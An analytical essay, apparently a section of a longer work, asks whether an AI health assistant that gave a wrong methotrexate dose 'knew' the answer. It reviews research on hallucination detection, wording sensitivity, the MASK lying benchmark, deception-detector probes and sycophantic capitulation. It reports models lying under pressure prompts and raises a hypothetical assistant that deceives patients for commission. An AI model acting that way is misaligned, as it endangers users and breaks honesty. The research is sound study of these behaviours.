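Semantic entropy detected errors well in its original tests. Farquhar and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for a version that ignores meaning. They stated that the method does not cover errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, or cases where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

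That exclusion has come to matter more. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples from errors that varied. As models grew, the varying errors became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about as bad as guessing and sometimes worse. *BEACON* (2026) reports scores on a newer benchmark of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for variants of SelfCheckGPT, but it promotes a rival method that combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals.

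An error can also become consistent within a single answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it, using long answers from four small models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims, so the models continued with less apparent uncertainty once a false claim was part of the context.

Widely varying answers to neutral questions therefore weaken the lawyer's case, because they suggest that the assistant has no stable tendency to give the right schedule.

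### Correct answers among the candidates not chosen

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can look for the correct answer there instead of sampling until it appears. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with nine open models in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. When a model gave "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state, for example, "Olympia" still had a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most likely tokens.

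Llama 3 8B's most likely token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time on questions drawn from Wikipedia data. At least one of its top five tokens matched 37–48% of the time, depending on how popular the subject was, according to the paper's tables (the text gives 57.9%). At least one of its top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, matched 87–91% of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that models store much more than they express.

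Some of that increase comes from generous scoring. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "land" would match "Maryland". With 100 candidates, some of these matches are probably coincidences. The tokens a model ranks highly also tend to be the right type of answer. After "The capital of Washington is", a model that has learned only which cities are in the state will rank all of them highly, including Olympia.

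In a second experiment, Tao and colleagues tested whether the models could use these candidates. The instructions had allowed the models to answer "unsure", so the researchers blocked that answer and had each model continue from its most likely informative token instead. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on popular subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral 7B's rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. The larger gain is some evidence of unexpressed information, but a model that can't answer "unsure" has to guess and will sometimes guess correctly.

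For the lawyer, finding the correct answer among the unchosen candidates is largely the same evidence as seeing it given occasionally. If "weekly" has a 15% probability at the decisive step, then at temperature 1 it will be the answer in about 15% of conversations. Its presence in the list of candidates explains the three correct transcripts but adds little to them as evidence. Knowing which wrong answers scored higher is more useful, which is why the ranking measure in *Inside-Out* compares every correct answer with every incorrect one.

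### Where "knew" begins

A correctness rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but a legal claim that requires knowledge has to succeed or fail. One way to turn the rate into a verdict is to set a fixed threshold and conclude that the system knew if it answered neutral questions correctly at least, say, 90% of the time.

Researchers have drawn such lines in very different places. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, gave a Google model ten differently prepared versions of each question. For each version, they took the likeliest answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the likeliest answer was always correct, "maybe known" if it was sometimes correct, "weakly known" if it was never correct but at least one of the 160 random samples was, and "unknown" if no answer was correct. By this count the model knew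 24% of the facts on the strictest reading and 64% on the loosest. A model with a correctness rate of 1% would meet the "weakly known" standard about 80% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the model seems to have been guessing at the occupation of a man called Scott McGrew. Its likeliest answers included "film director" and "actor", and the random samples included "musician" and, correctly, "journalist".

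*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) adopted a similar scheme but merged the two middle categories. Dragoi and colleagues prefer to state the threshold and vary it. On one set of mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.9% of the problems when the threshold for solving a problem was a 20% success rate, and 1.1% when it was 80%.

The categories predict later accuracy. After further training, the Google model answered 95–99% of test questions about highly known facts correctly, 53–70% for maybe known facts, 6–14% for weakly known facts and under 2% for unknown ones. This is good evidence that the rate measures something real, but it doesn't show where to draw the line, because accuracy falls steadily from one category to the next.

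An arbitrary threshold can still be usable, since speed limits are arbitrary too and the parties could agree on the threshold before anyone ran the test. Temperature is a more serious problem. In the earlier example with two candidate tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of "weekly" above a threshold of 80%. The assistant would then count as knowing the schedule, although nothing in the model had changed. The parties could use the temperature that was set when the assistant made the disputed statement. Even then, they would be measuring how reliably the product answers, and they would still need to show that this is what "knew" means.

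Another option is to replace the cutoff with degrees of belief, so that an assistant that says "weekly" 73% of the time believes to degree 0.73 that the schedule is weekly. This fits the data more naturally, but confidence doesn't work this way. A pharmacist who is 73% confident that methotrexate is weekly, and has to answer 20 times, will say "weekly" all 20 times, because it is the best answer each time. The assistant will say it about 15 times, because its rate depends on how its tokens are sampled as well as on the strength of any belief. Degrees of belief also don't remove the need for a cutoff, since someone still has to decide what degree makes a false statement a knowing falsehood. Many philosophers doubt that any degree short of certainty would be enough. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be extremely confident that it will lose, but does not seem to know this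 before the draw.

Researchers can also report only a model's behavior, without deciding whether it knew a statement was false. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked models 3,000 questions that they should have been unable or unlikely to answer, such as questions about invented entities or events after their training. They recorded whether each model declined, hedged, or gave an unqualified right or wrong answer. They chose the questions using the benchmark's rules and note that this is not a direct observation of what a model internally knows. The combined score still ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, so one can learn a good deal about a system without settling what it knows.

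In a dispute, the same approach would mean reporting only the assistant's correctness rate under each condition. That would not help a judge who must decide whether the assistant knew, and it is more cautious than the evidence requires. People can recognise clear cases of baldness without knowing exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Similarly, an assistant clearly has a stable disposition to give the right schedule if it does so in 1,000 conversations out of 1,000, and clearly lacks one if it does no better than random picking.

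A threshold is the most workable of the three options if it leaves a gap in the middle where neither "knew" nor "did not know" applies. Some philosophers accept such a gap for human beliefs too. The assistant that was right three times in 20 falls below the gap. The lawyer may still say that the weights might contain the schedule, but not that these answers show that they do.

### A reliable model with one unlucky draw

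The opposite case is harder. An assistant might answer "once a week" 95% of the time, both in the user's conversation and in response to neutral questions, but the user happened to receive one of the other 5%. Of 1,000 patients who asked the same way, about 50 would get the same dangerous answer.

Most of the argument now seems to succeed. The assistant has a strong disposition to give the right schedule in the disputed context itself, so premise 4 does not depend on an inference from other conversations. A strict test might still miss this disposition. Benchmarks such as *Claw-Eval* (2026) report both how often a system succeeds at least once in several trials and how often it succeeds every time. The second figure can be low even for a reliable system. A system that is right 95% of the time gets 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time, and it would fail a six-out-of-six standard, like the one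 Simhi and colleagues used, in about a quarter of attempts.

Yet it is odd to say that this assistant knowingly told the user something false, just as it would be odd to say so of a typist who knows the right word but hits the wrong key. If the assistant answered without reasoning first, its token scores at the decisive step were the same as in the 950 conversations where it answered correctly, and only the random number that selected the token differed. Whatever the assistant "knew" at that step was therefore the same in every conversation, and did not lead it to choose the falsehood.

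The rest of the assistant's answer may not help the lawyer either. Suppose it went on to explain at length why a daily dose keeps the level of the drug steady. In a person, such elaboration might suggest a deliberate lie. But in Chakrabarti's experiments, a false claim, compared with a true one, made the next claim up to 1.7 times as likely to be false. An assistant can therefore sample one wrong token by chance and then produce a fluent, detailed defence of the error.

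Randomness does not rule out a knowing falsehood. Suppose a shopkeeper rolls a twenty-sided die for each customer and lies about the price whenever it shows a 1. Which customers hear the lie is random, but the shopkeeper adopted the rule in order to deceive. If another shopkeeper misread the price list 5% of the time, a reader could not tell the two apart even from a thousand transcripts collected under the same conditions.

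Telling them apart would require changing the conditions and checking whether the false prices become more common when they are profitable, as with the pharmacy labels that matched how customers paid. If the assistant says "once a day" to 5% of users whatever the circumstances, variation within a condition is enough to explain the disputed statement. If the figure is 5% for most users and 60% for one identifiable group, the lawyer has found a difference between conditions that random sampling alone would not produce.

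## How wording, format and language change the answer

A difference in wording could lead the assistant to tell one group of users "once a day" far more often than everyone else, which random sampling would not do. Perhaps the people in that group all asked whether to take their methotrexate in the morning or the evening, while the others asked how often to take it. In that case, nobody would have had a motive to deceive them. Premise 4 of the lawyer's argument, that the right schedule was available to the assistant when it made the disputed statement, would still be doubtful, because information that comes out in response to one question may not come out in response to another.

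### From a question to an answer

A model turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers, and every layer revises those lists in two steps. First, attention heads copy information between tokens, so that the list at the last token comes to reflect "methotrexate", "arthritis" and "how often" together. Then a component called an MLP adds further numbers that depend on what is already in the list. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes research that locates stored facts mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers. These MLPs work somewhat like a memory with keys and values. When the list contains a certain pattern (the key), the MLP adds the numbers that training has attached to it (the value). After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last token into a score for every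 possible next token.

Several keys can match at once. In a simplified picture, "methotrexate" with "arthritis" raises the score of "weekly", "methotrexate" with "cancer" raises the score of "daily", and a mention of tablets at breakfast raises "daily" for almost any drug. These contributions add up, and changing the wording changes which keys match and how strongly. The model can therefore answer "daily" for an arthritis patient even when its association between methotrexate, arthritis and "weekly" is intact. This process doesn't require the model to compare "daily" with the correct schedule and reject the correct one.

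The winner seems to emerge late. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that first stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. They read off the scores of both cities after every layer, and the two separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, took the list of numbers at the last token of a question in its original wording and copied it into the same place in a reworded version. Just before the halfway point, this produced the right answer 38% of the time, hardly better than the 36% they got by copying from a question about a different fact. In the last quarter of the layers, the figures were 87% and 7%. (By then the copied numbers come close to being the answer, so the 87% is unsurprising. The result from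 the middle layers is more interesting, because it suggests that the question has not yet settled which fact will come out.)

### The reversal curse

Sometimes a model can produce a fact in one direction but not the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". In one set of sentences, the name always came before the description. When a prompt gave the description and left the model to supply the name, the right name was no more likely than a random word, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

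The effect still appears in models newer than those of 2023. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-word training left accuracy on reversed questions near 0%, even when the training text showed many other facts in both directions. When the models also had to fill in hidden words during training, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, named the right celebrity 45% of the time, and BERT-Large, an older kind of model that reads text in both directions, did so 86% of the time. Accuracy fell back to 0% when the training never hid the names, so the models never had to produce them from the description.

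Even the successful models seem to have stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal states for the two were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversed facts from almost nothing to 50% by changing only its training data, so the curse is not a fixed limit of the technology. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order of words in the training text and finds that models can learn inverse relations as such. A model that has learned what "husband"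 and "wife" mean may still be unable to name Alice when asked for Bob's wife. Large models have been trained on most well-known facts in many orders, which must help, but Calderon and colleagues still found that the direction of the question and the obscurity of the fact were the two systematic causes of failed recall in them.

A model can recall a fact in one direction and not the other, which makes premise 3 less simple than it looked. The premise treats "the correct information" as one item that the assistant either holds or lacks. Suppose the lawyer asks which arthritis drug patients take once a week, and the assistant answers "methotrexate". That is good evidence that the assistant can name the drug when given the weekly schedule, but the patient needed it to give the schedule for a named drug.

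### Short questions and long ones

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested whether models answer a factual question differently when it is part of a longer request. From 600 Wikipedia articles they produced 3,000 short questions, five per article, and 600 long questions that each combined the five from one article. They tested 16 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, always taking the most likely token. Nearly all the models did better on the short questions. Depending on the model, 22–27% of the facts were answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other, and in most of these cases the correct answer came from the short question.

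In the long answers, accuracy also fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Right and wrong answers came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones in a row.

The runs are weaker evidence than they appear. Half of the articles were among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least viewed, so a model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about a famous subject and would do well on the fifth anyway. The decline with position may also have arisen because the model that wrote the questions tended to start with better-known facts. Comparing short and long questions avoids both problems because the facts are the same. The comparison also has some support from inside four small models, which used more of the same components across the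 two formats for facts they got right in both than for facts they got right in only one. The difference was modest (an overlap of 32% against 27%).

The user in the methotrexate case asked about the new prescription after discussing several other medicines, while the lawyer asked only about methotrexate. If a model of this kind gave the lawyer the right schedule and the user the wrong one, that would fit a common pattern.

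### Other formats, contexts and languages

Shi and colleagues varied the question more systematically, in tests of 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, covers 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematical problems. Each of the 4,411 items has an original question and versions that change the phrasing, format, surrounding context or language but not the correct answer, for a total of 76,766 queries.

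A model that answered the original question correctly could still get other versions of it wrong. On items that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered correctly in their original form, it got the other versions right 84% of the time when its internal representation of the item stayed similar across versions, and 66% of the time when the representation shifted. Some of the errors look arbitrary. When the context or language changed, the answer for the location of a Mexican municipality changed to Pakistan, and the answer for the network of the television series *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon to MTV.

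Accuracy dropped sharply in several of the four model families when the language changed. The key-and-value picture would predict this, since a question in Portuguese contains different tokens from its English translation and may match different keys. An assistant could tell a patient who asks in Portuguese "once a day" and a lawyer who asks in English "once a week", and the difference would be almost no evidence of bad faith. Some of the measured drop could come from flawed translations, since ChatGPT translated the questions and each of the 20 people who checked them checked a separate part.

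These open models are well behind the current leaders, whose effects may differ in size. The best evidence on a stronger model is in *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small model to rewrite factual questions and rewarded it when a rewrite kept the meaning but made another model answer wrongly. On one set of questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single rewrite produced a wrong answer about 10% of the time, and at least one of five rewrites did so for about 26% of the questions. On two other sets, at least one of five rewrites produced a wrong answer for between 12% and 18% of the questions. Ordinary users don't word questions to cause errors, so their wording should cause them less often.

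The lawyer starts from a wrong answer and searches for wordings that produce a right one, but finding one doesn't prove that the assistant knew the schedule all along. Yu and colleagues did the reverse, and found wordings that produced wrong answers for a quarter of the facts GPT-5 had just stated correctly. By the lawyer's reasoning, those wrong answers would prove that GPT-5 never knew these facts, which isn't a sensible conclusion either.

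### Semantic illusions and confabulations

Kim and colleagues use the lawyer's kind of search to classify errors. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in 30 paraphrases that add no hints. They combine each paraphrase with each of three instructions to answer briefly and each of five decoding settings (ways of choosing tokens), which makes 450 combinations per question. One setting always picks the most likely token. The other four sample at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 from the most likely tokens that together hold 80% or 95% of the probability. A second version of the test adds a fourth instruction, which invites the model to say "I don't know".

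The error then gets one of three labels. The shares below are for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions, with ten paraphrases per question. Kim and colleagues assembled the questions to cover every label, so the shares do not show how common each type of error is in ordinary use.

| Label | What it takes | Share of errors | Share when one instruction invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
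| Semantic illusion | At least one combination produces the correct answer | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | None does, but the model admits uncertainty at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Confabulation | None does, and every answer is wrong and unhedged | 36% | 4% |

(Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for wrong answers that come and go with the random seed. If the right answer sometimes appears in between, Kim and colleagues would call the error a semantic illusion.)

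The labels mark a real difference, because correction methods that rely on signs of uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. The paraphrases also did not give away the answer. Kim and colleagues checked whether rewording a question generally made the correct answer more probable, and the average change was close to zero for both types of error.

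Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the decoding settings made little difference to the labels. Llama gave identical text under two settings only 34% of the time, but the label was the same 85% of the time.

A fact's label can stay the same even when the answers vary widely with wording. Among the semantic illusions, the median share of the 30 paraphrases that produced a correct answer was 0.17 for Gemma (about five wordings) and 0.13 for Llama (about four). Most ways of asking about a typical "accessible" fact therefore got the wrong answer. If each wording had an independent 17% chance of success, ten wordings would still produce at least one correct answer 84% of the time, and one is enough for the label "accessible".

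### A test that can move in only one direction

An error counts as a semantic illusion if *any* prompt gets the correct answer from the model, no matter how many later attempts fail. More testing can therefore reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues point this out. They treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach, and they describe the labels as diagnostic tools, not as properties of the model.

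This design is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which errors a better prompt could fix, but poor for a dispute, because the side that wants the answer "accessible" can keep asking. As with repeated sampling, 450 attempts would almost certainly include a lucky guess. Using about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, as recommended, limits this problem only if the investigator fixes the number in advance and stops there.

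Grading mistakes push in the same direction. If a grader wrongly accepts one answer out of hundreds, the label changes for good.

### The Moses question

Kim and colleagues take the term "semantic illusion" from research in which people are asked how many animals Moses took on the ark. A person accepts a falsehood, but answers correctly elsewhere and has the correct information in a memory that works. On a generous reading, this satisfies the lawyer's first four premises. Yet the error is honest, because "Moses" is close enough in meaning to "Noah" that people miss the substitution while they focus on the number of animals.

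A patient could easily ask the health assistant a Moses question, such as "Should I take my daily methotrexate in the morning or the evening?" The word "daily" is the mistake, and an assistant that answers "in the morning" has confirmed it. The same assistant might say "once a week" every time it is asked directly how often to take the drug.

The parallel is limited, though, in a way that doesn't help the lawyer. Someone who falls for the Moses question would still name Noah in nearly any straightforward wording. For the median semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' data, correct answers were the exception, even though the questions were ordinary trivia with no trap. A person who could name Noah in only one wording out of six would seem to remember the story faintly, rather than to have known it and slipped.

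### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Some of this instability may come from the grading rather than the models. If one wording of a question tends to produce the phrase a grading program expects and another produces a synonym, a program that matches only words will report a large effect of wording even though the model's answers mean the same thing. Answers that exceed a length limit cause the same problem.

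Fouilhé and colleagues report that changing only the form of the question shifted how often a model gave the memorised capital by up to 95 percentage points (their abstract says 80). One of their scoring methods looked for the city's name in the first ten tokens, which would penalise a model that begins with a preamble. They therefore also compared the probabilities of the two full names. The two methods' results correlated highly, so scoring is unlikely to explain most of the effect. However, every prompt also contained a false statement about the capital, so the 95-point figure is a poor guide to neutral questions.

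By a rough calculation, grading errors could account for around half of the inconsistency between short and long answers. The language model that graded the answers agreed with a human 92.0% of the time on short answers and 94.8% on long ones. If the human was always right and the grader's mistakes were independent, those mistakes would make about 12% of facts look inconsistent even in a perfectly consistent model. The observed figure was 22–27%. Grading errors would not so easily explain why the short answer was usually the correct one, or why accuracy fell by 21 points from the first fact to the fifth.

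Other studies are less exposed to grading errors. Shi and colleagues used two language models to grade the factual questions, found that they very rarely disagreed, and had three people decide the cases where they did. A paraphrase may also ask a different question from the original. If the lawyer's rewording drops "for rheumatoid arthritis", then "daily" may be a correct answer about a cancer regimen, which would not contradict the answer to the original question.

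The scoring objection matters little in the methotrexate case, because the lawyer has a few dozen transcripts and can read them. It matters more when an expert cites published rates to show how often similar models contradict themselves.

### What is left of premise 4

In premise 4, "available" can mean that some question would have brought out the weekly schedule, or that the user's own question could readily have done so. The lawyer's transcripts support the first meaning, but the argument depends on the second, because the assistant could not use information at that moment if the user's words could not bring it out. A fact that comes out in one wording out of six is available in the first sense but barely in the second.

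The lawyer can fairly reply that this assistant says "once a week" to almost every neutral question, in many wordings, so its case is very different from the median semantic illusion. Even rewrites designed to cause errors misled GPT-5 only about one time in ten, so wording would be unlikely to cause an innocent error in any given conversation.

But the lawyer is looking at the user's conversation because it went wrong, so it isn't a random sample. If a million patients ask about methotrexate and an unlucky wording makes the assistant answer wrongly in 1% of cases, 10,000 patients get a wrong answer, and the client could be any one of them. Consistently correct answers to a broad range of neutral questions make it more certain that the assistant has the schedule stored. They do much less to show why this answer was wrong, just as a correct answer from the pharmacist the next morning would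 not explain the wrong label.

The two explanations predict that the error will appear under different conditions. If wording causes it, the system should often say "once a day" when patients mention breakfast or ask about mornings, and rarely when they ask "how often", regardless of who stands to gain. If the error instead becomes more common when the company's instructions mention a commission on every tablet sold, while the patient's words stay exactly the same, the patient's wording can't be the reason for the increase.

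## Whether a belief shown in one conversation was held in another

Suppose the lawyer obtains the company's instructions to the assistant, and they do mention a commission on every tablet sold. Taking the same dose of methotrexate daily instead of weekly requires seven times as many tablets, so the assistant had a possible reason to say "once a day". But the lawyer's evidence that it believed the right schedule was once a week comes from other conversations, in which it had no such reason. Premise 4 therefore holds only if the assistant also held that belief in the disputed conversation.

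We assume without noticing that a person who shows a belief in one conversation also holds it in the next. A pharmacist who knows on Monday that methotrexate is a weekly drug still knows it on Tuesday, unless something has changed their mind. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, but its answers, and perhaps its beliefs, also depend on the context, which differs between conversations. A belief it showed in one conversation may therefore not have been held in another.

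### The case for carrying the belief over

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark relies on this step, since it counts an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's stable answer to neutral questions. The benchmark has 1,500 examples with pressure prompts written by people. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of these private to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a web page from one of the two organisations behind the test, gives "whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths" as the ­subject of a neutral question. For a yes-or-no fact like this, all five neutral answers must be consistent, or the model gets the label "no belief". A model that chose yes or no at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of giving five consistent answers.

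Ren and colleagues used another language model to classify which version of the fact each answer commits to. When they judged 150 examples by hand, their results matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, so about one in seven automatic results may be wrong.

Random sampling cannot explain the lie rates of 27% to 63% that Ren and colleagues list for models of early 2025. A model that answered correctly 95% of the time in every context would be labelled as lying by chance in only about 4% of examples. The researchers also ran the pressure prompts ten times each on most of the 30 models they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples in a single run, and at least once in ten runs on 42.1%. If every example had carried the same 26.6% risk, the second figure would have been about 95%. The model must have lied often on some examples and rarely or never on most, which suggests that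 the content of the prompt mattered much more than chance.

Those rates are now out of date. Scale Labs keeps a leaderboard of honesty scores on the 500 private examples. The score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 49.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.3, but the later Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning on, scores 95.3, and the highest score is 96.3. Progress has been uneven. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only four of the models it covers scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

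In the original study, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a later one-person project, covers seven newer models. Most fit that pattern, but two were far more honest than it would predict.

A model can get a high honesty score without usually telling the truth under pressure, because evasive answers and cases of "no belief" both count as honest. Together they make up about 25–35% of responses, according to Scale Labs. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly stated its belief in only 47.6% of the examples. A model could also improve its score by answering neutral questions less consistently, since that would produce more cases of "no belief".

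xAI has applied the same reasoning to its own models. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure how often the model lies, and the later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a variant called MASK-Rectified among its tests of behavior.

MASK shows convincingly that pressure changes what models say. But calling the changed answer a lie also requires assuming that the pressure prompt did not change the model's belief.

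### Role-play and changed belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question the assumption that a model still holds in one conversation a belief it showed in another. A prompt may change what the model believes, in which case its answer is sincere. Or the prompt may lead the model to play a character, in which case it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

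One MASK example casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has hushed up an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in a reply full of stage directions about its rigid posture and unflinching gaze. MASK would count this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. When they asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such instructions in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the person who wrote them was an AI safety researcher. (Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may themselves draw attention to how artificial the prompts are.)

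The researchers then ran a MASK scenario, told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, and asked about its identity. It almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

Gemini responded very differently to a plainer prompt, in which Smith and colleagues' instructions simply told it that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. It kept the false identity under ordinary questioning, and gave it up only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled attempts to bypass its safeguards. When the instructions instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the false identity. This difference suggests that Gemini was not merely obeying the plainer prompt, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself.

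That conclusion is plausible, though the comparison doesn't settle it. A model told to "pretend" has a role to drop when asked to stop role-playing, but a model told that it *is* Qwen may treat that request as not applying to it. Smith and colleagues themselves note that questioning is unreliable when a model may be keeping up a lie. Identity is also an unusual kind of fact, because companies routinely tell models who they are in their instructions, so a model has good reason to accept it. One line of instructions seems less likely to displace what a model learned about the dosing schedule of methotrexate, which may appear in thousands of training documents.

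The two objections challenge different premises of the lawyer's argument. Role-play threatens premise 1, that the system put the statement forward as true, but can be consistent with premise 4, that the system knew the statement was false. An actor who plays a quack knows that the medical advice in the script is wrong but does not put it forward as true. A changed belief defeats premise 4 instead, because the system asserts the falsehood without knowing that it is false.

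Role-play is a weak defence for the health assistant. The company may have given it a name and a cheerful manner, but the role of a competent health assistant does not call for wrong doses, and the patient had no way to know that any of it was fiction. The possibility that the assistant's belief changed between conversations deserves more serious consideration.

### Whether a persona changes more than the words

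Probes offer some evidence about whether a model's beliefs change when it plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures like Darwin, then scored false statements the figure would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

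Instructions to play a historical figure changed what the model said but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. Even training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of the figure's period beliefs by only 0.05. The model's behavior also suggested a shallow commitment to what it said. Sturgeon and colleagues presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then objected that many experts disagreed. The model stood by the claim 14% of the time, and it relied on such claims in 35% of follow-up questions whose answers depended on them.

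More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12. After it, the model defended the claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. Belief in the working sense can therefore change by degrees, and retraining appears to change it more than a prompt does. This favours the lawyer, because the company's instructions and the user's messages were only text in the context.

The probe results need some caution because the persona prompts did have a selective effect. They lowered the scores of false statements the figure would have rejected more than the scores of false statements the figure would have accepted. It is also uncertain what a truth probe detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models that played flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. Many failed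 to flag the falsehoods, and further tests suggested that the probes often tracked how likely an answer was or whether it followed the instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question of which belief was active by defining a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently when asked a question five times as an ordinary helpful assistant. They count any later statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing, because a user who receives a falsehood runs the same risk whatever produced it. That makes sense for safety monitoring, but in a dispute about what a model knew, relying on this definition would mean assuming premise 4 instead of proving it.

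### When a user talks a model out of the right answer

A conversation can also lead an assistant to give a wrong answer instead of a correct one when it isn't playing a character. Suppose the assistant had first told the user "once a week", then given in when the user insisted that the doctor said daily. The lawyer would then have both answers in one transcript, a few messages apart.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied this situation with a procedure they call Knowledge Answer Divergence. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when worded in two different ways. They then pressed a particular false answer on the model in up to four messages, using contradiction, confident assertion, repetition and finally an appeal to authority. As soon as the model explicitly accepted the false answer, they saved the conversation, which let them continue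 it in several separate ways from the same point.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, accepted the false answer for 300 of 313 questions. When Dutta and colleagues asked those 300 again within the same conversation, it answered only 24 correctly. A small DeepSeek model accepted the false answer almost as often, for 62 of 67 questions, but it answered all 62 correctly when asked again.

A more controlled experiment used 46 of Llama's saved conversations. Every version ended with the same question and an instruction telling Llama to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. Only the conversation history differed.

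| History before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| Original question and the model's own correct answer | 32 |
| Original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The gap between 16 and 42 is far too large to be due to chance. Its exact size is less certain, because an earlier run of the same full conversations under slightly different technical conditions gave 7 correct answers instead of 16. The corresponding gaps for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the experiment were not statistically significant. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models through online services, and 79 of 87 answers were correct with the full history, compared with 75 of 87 in a new conversation. The lasting displacement seen in Llama is evidently not universal, so resolving a dispute would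 require results for the model involved.

### Suppressed knowledge, changed belief or blocked retrieval

In the 30 conversations where Llama failed to give the right answer, it may still have had that answer and given way to the user. Of all the explanations, suppressed knowledge of this kind comes closest to what the lawyer needs. But a model that was only humouring the user should return to the right answer when told to ignore what the user said. Llama usually did not do so when given that instruction, so the explanation fits the small DeepSeek model better. Even the DeepSeek model's answers would look the same if it had made a genuine mistake and then corrected it.

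If the pressure instead changed Llama's belief, telling it to use its own knowledge would not help, because it would now believe the false answer. Another experiment by Dutta and colleagues gives this reading some support. Across 167 saved conversations from several models, they compared a history that asserted the false claim with one that quoted it as explicitly unverified. The models repeated the falsehood 70 times in the first condition and 13 times in the second. A reasonable believer would also give less weight to an unverified claim. However, the word "unverified" is a warning, and it could lead a model to avoid the claim even if the model did not believe it in either condition.

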